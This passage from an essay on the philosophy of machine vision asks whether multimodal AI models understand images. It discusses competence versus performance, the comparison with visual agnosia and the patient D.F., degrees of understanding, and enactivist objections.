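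The argument from children assumes that harder skills are built from the skills a small child has. *BabyVision* concludes from its tests that models "still lack fundamental visual primitives". Simple skills may well come first in people, but *Visual Language Models show widespread visual deficits on neuropsychological tests* (2025) suggests that models develop differently. The study gave 51 tests, many of them clinical, to GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. Each model had deficits on 16 to 18 tests that would count as clinically significant in a person, mostly in tasks such as comparing lines or separating overlapping shapes. Yet on average the models named objects slightly better than people did. A model that can't compare two lines may therefore still recognize objects well. These models are two years old, but one such case is enough to challenge the assumption that harder skills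 depend on simpler ones.

A human-like pattern of errors is therefore a poor requirement. Millière and Rathkopf call it "mechanistic chauvinism" to assume that a method unlike ours can't be a real competence. The opposite mistake is to hold machines to a standard people don't meet. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) uses Cameron Buckner's word for this, "anthropofabulation", and gives the example of excusing people's grammatical slips while counting a model's against it. Human-like errors don't prove understanding either. People also use height in a picture as a clue to distance, so a model that makes the corresponding mistake shares a rule of thumb with us.

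Errors are useful evidence of how a model reached its answer. A model that says a five-legged horse has four legs has probably answered from memory, even if a person would have made the same mistake.

### When the information was there

Models sometimes give a wrong answer even though their activations contain the right one. Psychologists distinguish competence, the underlying ability, from performance on a particular occasion, and *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that a single failure can't prove that an ability is absent. According to Millière and Rathkopf, a model may fail despite having the ability because the task also requires an irrelevant skill, the model has too few computing steps, or another mechanism interferes.

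Each has a likely counterpart in vision. A model copying a coloured grid has to keep its place in a long list of numbers. A model that sees a picture once, at low resolution, may need a second look. And a model that has just chosen correctly between "left" and "right" can still wrongly pick another spatial word, such as "behind".

This reasoning risks excusing any failure. Researchers can test it by removing the suspected obstacle and checking whether the model then answers correctly without further training. The models that failed when offered three spatial words pass this test, because they answered correctly when offered two. They understood the relation, or at least could tell left from right, and a wrong answer to the longer question doesn't show that they couldn't.

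Han and colleagues' video model fails the test because it needed further training to use what its encoder had captured. Before that training, only an outside probe could recover the direction of time, so it would be odd to say the model understood it. A wrong answer can therefore show a lack of understanding even when the information was present, if no part of the model could use it.

Harding's criteria lead to a similar conclusion, since one of them requires that a system use the information for the task in question. *Representation in large language models* objects that if every representation is tied to one task, the concept explains much less. For example, with the two-word and three-word questions, it seems more informative to say that a model has one representation of left and right, which sometimes fails to determine the answer, than to say that it has a separate representation for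 each number of options.

The wording of a prompt can also affect whether information reaches the answer. In eight of the ten models Wang and Xu tested, "Let's think step by step" almost eliminated the markers' immediate effect on the answer letter, while asking the model to describe where it saw the object preserved some effect in all ten. Because the researchers injected the markers, this result shows when information can reach the answer, not how often the models would have answered correctly.

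### Agnosia and where the comparison misleads

The term "digital agnosia" in *Grid2Matrix* comes from medicine. According to *Assessing higher-order visual functions*, visual agnosia is a failure to recognise things by sight despite adequate eyesight, language and general mental ability. In the associative form, a person perceives an object well but can't recognise what it is. In the apperceptive form, the person's perception of shape is impaired.

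The closest human parallel to a model that has information it can't report is a patient known as D.F., who developed agnosia for shapes after carbon monoxide poisoning. *How do the two visual streams interact with each other?* describes an experiment in which researchers turned a slot to different angles. D.F.'s reports of the angle bore little or no relation to the actual angle, but when she posted a card through the slot, her hand began turning the right way as soon as it moved. *The Two Visual Systems Hypothesis* (Whitwell, Milner and Goodale, 2014) reviews the explanation this case inspired, in which one pathway in the brain builds what we consciously see and another guides action.

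D.F.'s hand movements showed that the information had survived. In *Grid2Matrix*, the evidence came from a classifier that the researchers trained, and the model itself did not use the information. A real counterpart to D.F. would be a model that states the wrong location for a button on a screen but clicks on it correctly. Researchers could look for such cases in models that operate computers.

The symptoms are also nearly reversed. A person with agnosia can't recognize a kettle by sight, whereas multimodal models are best at naming objects like kettles and have trouble with the pattern on the tiles behind them. Doctors rule out a language problem before they diagnose agnosia, but when a model miscopies a grid, the part that generates the answer is one of the main possible causes. The models also never had the ability and then lost it, while *Differentiation of Types of Visual Agnosia Using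 EEG* describes a disorder that usually follows damage to a working visual system, although some people seem to have it from birth.

The word "agnosia" also implies that sensation is intact. A probe shows that someone could recover the grid's colours from a list of numbers, but it has no bearing on whether the model has any sensation.

### Degrees and fragments

Freeborn thinks the two opening questions conflict only if understanding is all or nothing. The astronomer Tycho Brahe could use tables of past observations to predict where Mars would be. Kepler derived the positions from an ellipse, and Newton derived the ellipse from a law of force. Each understood more than the one before. Freeborn thinks neural networks often have real but "fractured" understanding, made of pieces that work locally but aren't unified by a few general principles.

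In *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, Beckmann and Queloz (2025) distinguish three kinds of understanding. Conceptual understanding connects the many appearances of one thing. For example, a feature in Claude 3 Sonnet responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and in images. When researchers amplified the feature, the model generated text claiming to be the bridge. State-of-the-world understanding connects such concepts into facts, and principled understanding finds the rule behind the facts. They stress that better mechanisms exist alongside crude shortcuts in the same model.

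In vision, recognising a kettle from any side would be conceptual understanding, and current models do this well. Keeping track of what stands to the kettle's left would be understanding of the state of the scene, and models manage this fairly well in simple cases. Knowing how distance changes a picture would be principled understanding, and models do this unevenly.

Freeborn treats understanding as a matter of degree, but this doesn't make the claim impossible to refute, because not every success counts as a little understanding. Memorising counts for nothing, and a shortcut doesn't count as a grasp of the real structure. A better objection is that the account sets aside awareness and much of what people ordinarily mean by understanding, which Freeborn partly concedes by calling it deliberately thin. A sceptic who means those things can accept all the evidence and still deny that the model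 understands.

### Whether seeing requires a body

For enactivists, no amount of internal structure would be enough for visual understanding, because perceiving is a kind of skill. *Toward Enactive Artificial Intelligence* (2026) explains this skill as mastery of how our movements change what we sense, which makes perception inseparable from action. *Not Cheating on the Turing Test* (2022) traces the view to Francisco Varela and colleagues, for whom cognition brings forth a world and a mind through a history of action rather than representing a ready-made world.

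*A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models* (2025) argues that a multimodal model that links pictures of coffee cups to words still lacks direct perceptual contact with cups, because people made those pictures with a device. By contrast, Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière, cited in Xie and Alanwar's survey of the debate, argue that language models can refer to things in the world without having a body.

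*Visual Perception and the Emergence of Minimal Representation* accepts internal structures, but holds that a neural structure has content only if its accuracy matters to how an organism deals with its surroundings. This is Williams's test of success relevance with the added requirement of a living system. Williams also allows training to define success, so a multimodal model could meet Williams's standard as long as its training rewarded answers that depended on the image and not answers that could be inferred from the text alone.

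D.F. is a problem for the idea that skilled action is enough for visual understanding. *Perceiving affordances and the problem of visually indiscernible kinds* reports that she grasped objects well, but often not by the part needed to use them, such as the handle of a hammer. A robot can also act successfully by relying on a shortcut. One policy that Xie and Alanwar tested carried out its instruction in 97% of trials when only the instruction identified the task, but in none when the layout of the scene did.

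These cases don't settle whether action is necessary. A model that crops and enlarges a picture changes its own input by acting, which is a limited version of moving one's eyes. An enactivist can answer that the view requires much more than this, since *Toward Enactive Artificial Intelligence* also lists experience, autonomy and embodiment. If those are part of the meaning of "perceive", no test of a disembodied model could count against the view, and the disagreement is about which concept to use.

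*Computational Thought Experiments for a More Rigorous Philosophy and Science* (2024) offers a criterion that is easier to test. The system must have sensorimotor representations that it treats as coming from outside, and it must try to explain them with a model of the outside world. It doesn't need an actual causal connection to that world. The paper concludes that this criterion rules out multimodal models such as GPT-4V and LLaVA. A model without a body could meet at least part of it by reliably distinguishing an image it has received from one it only expects, but the models in *MIRAGE* did not do this reliably.
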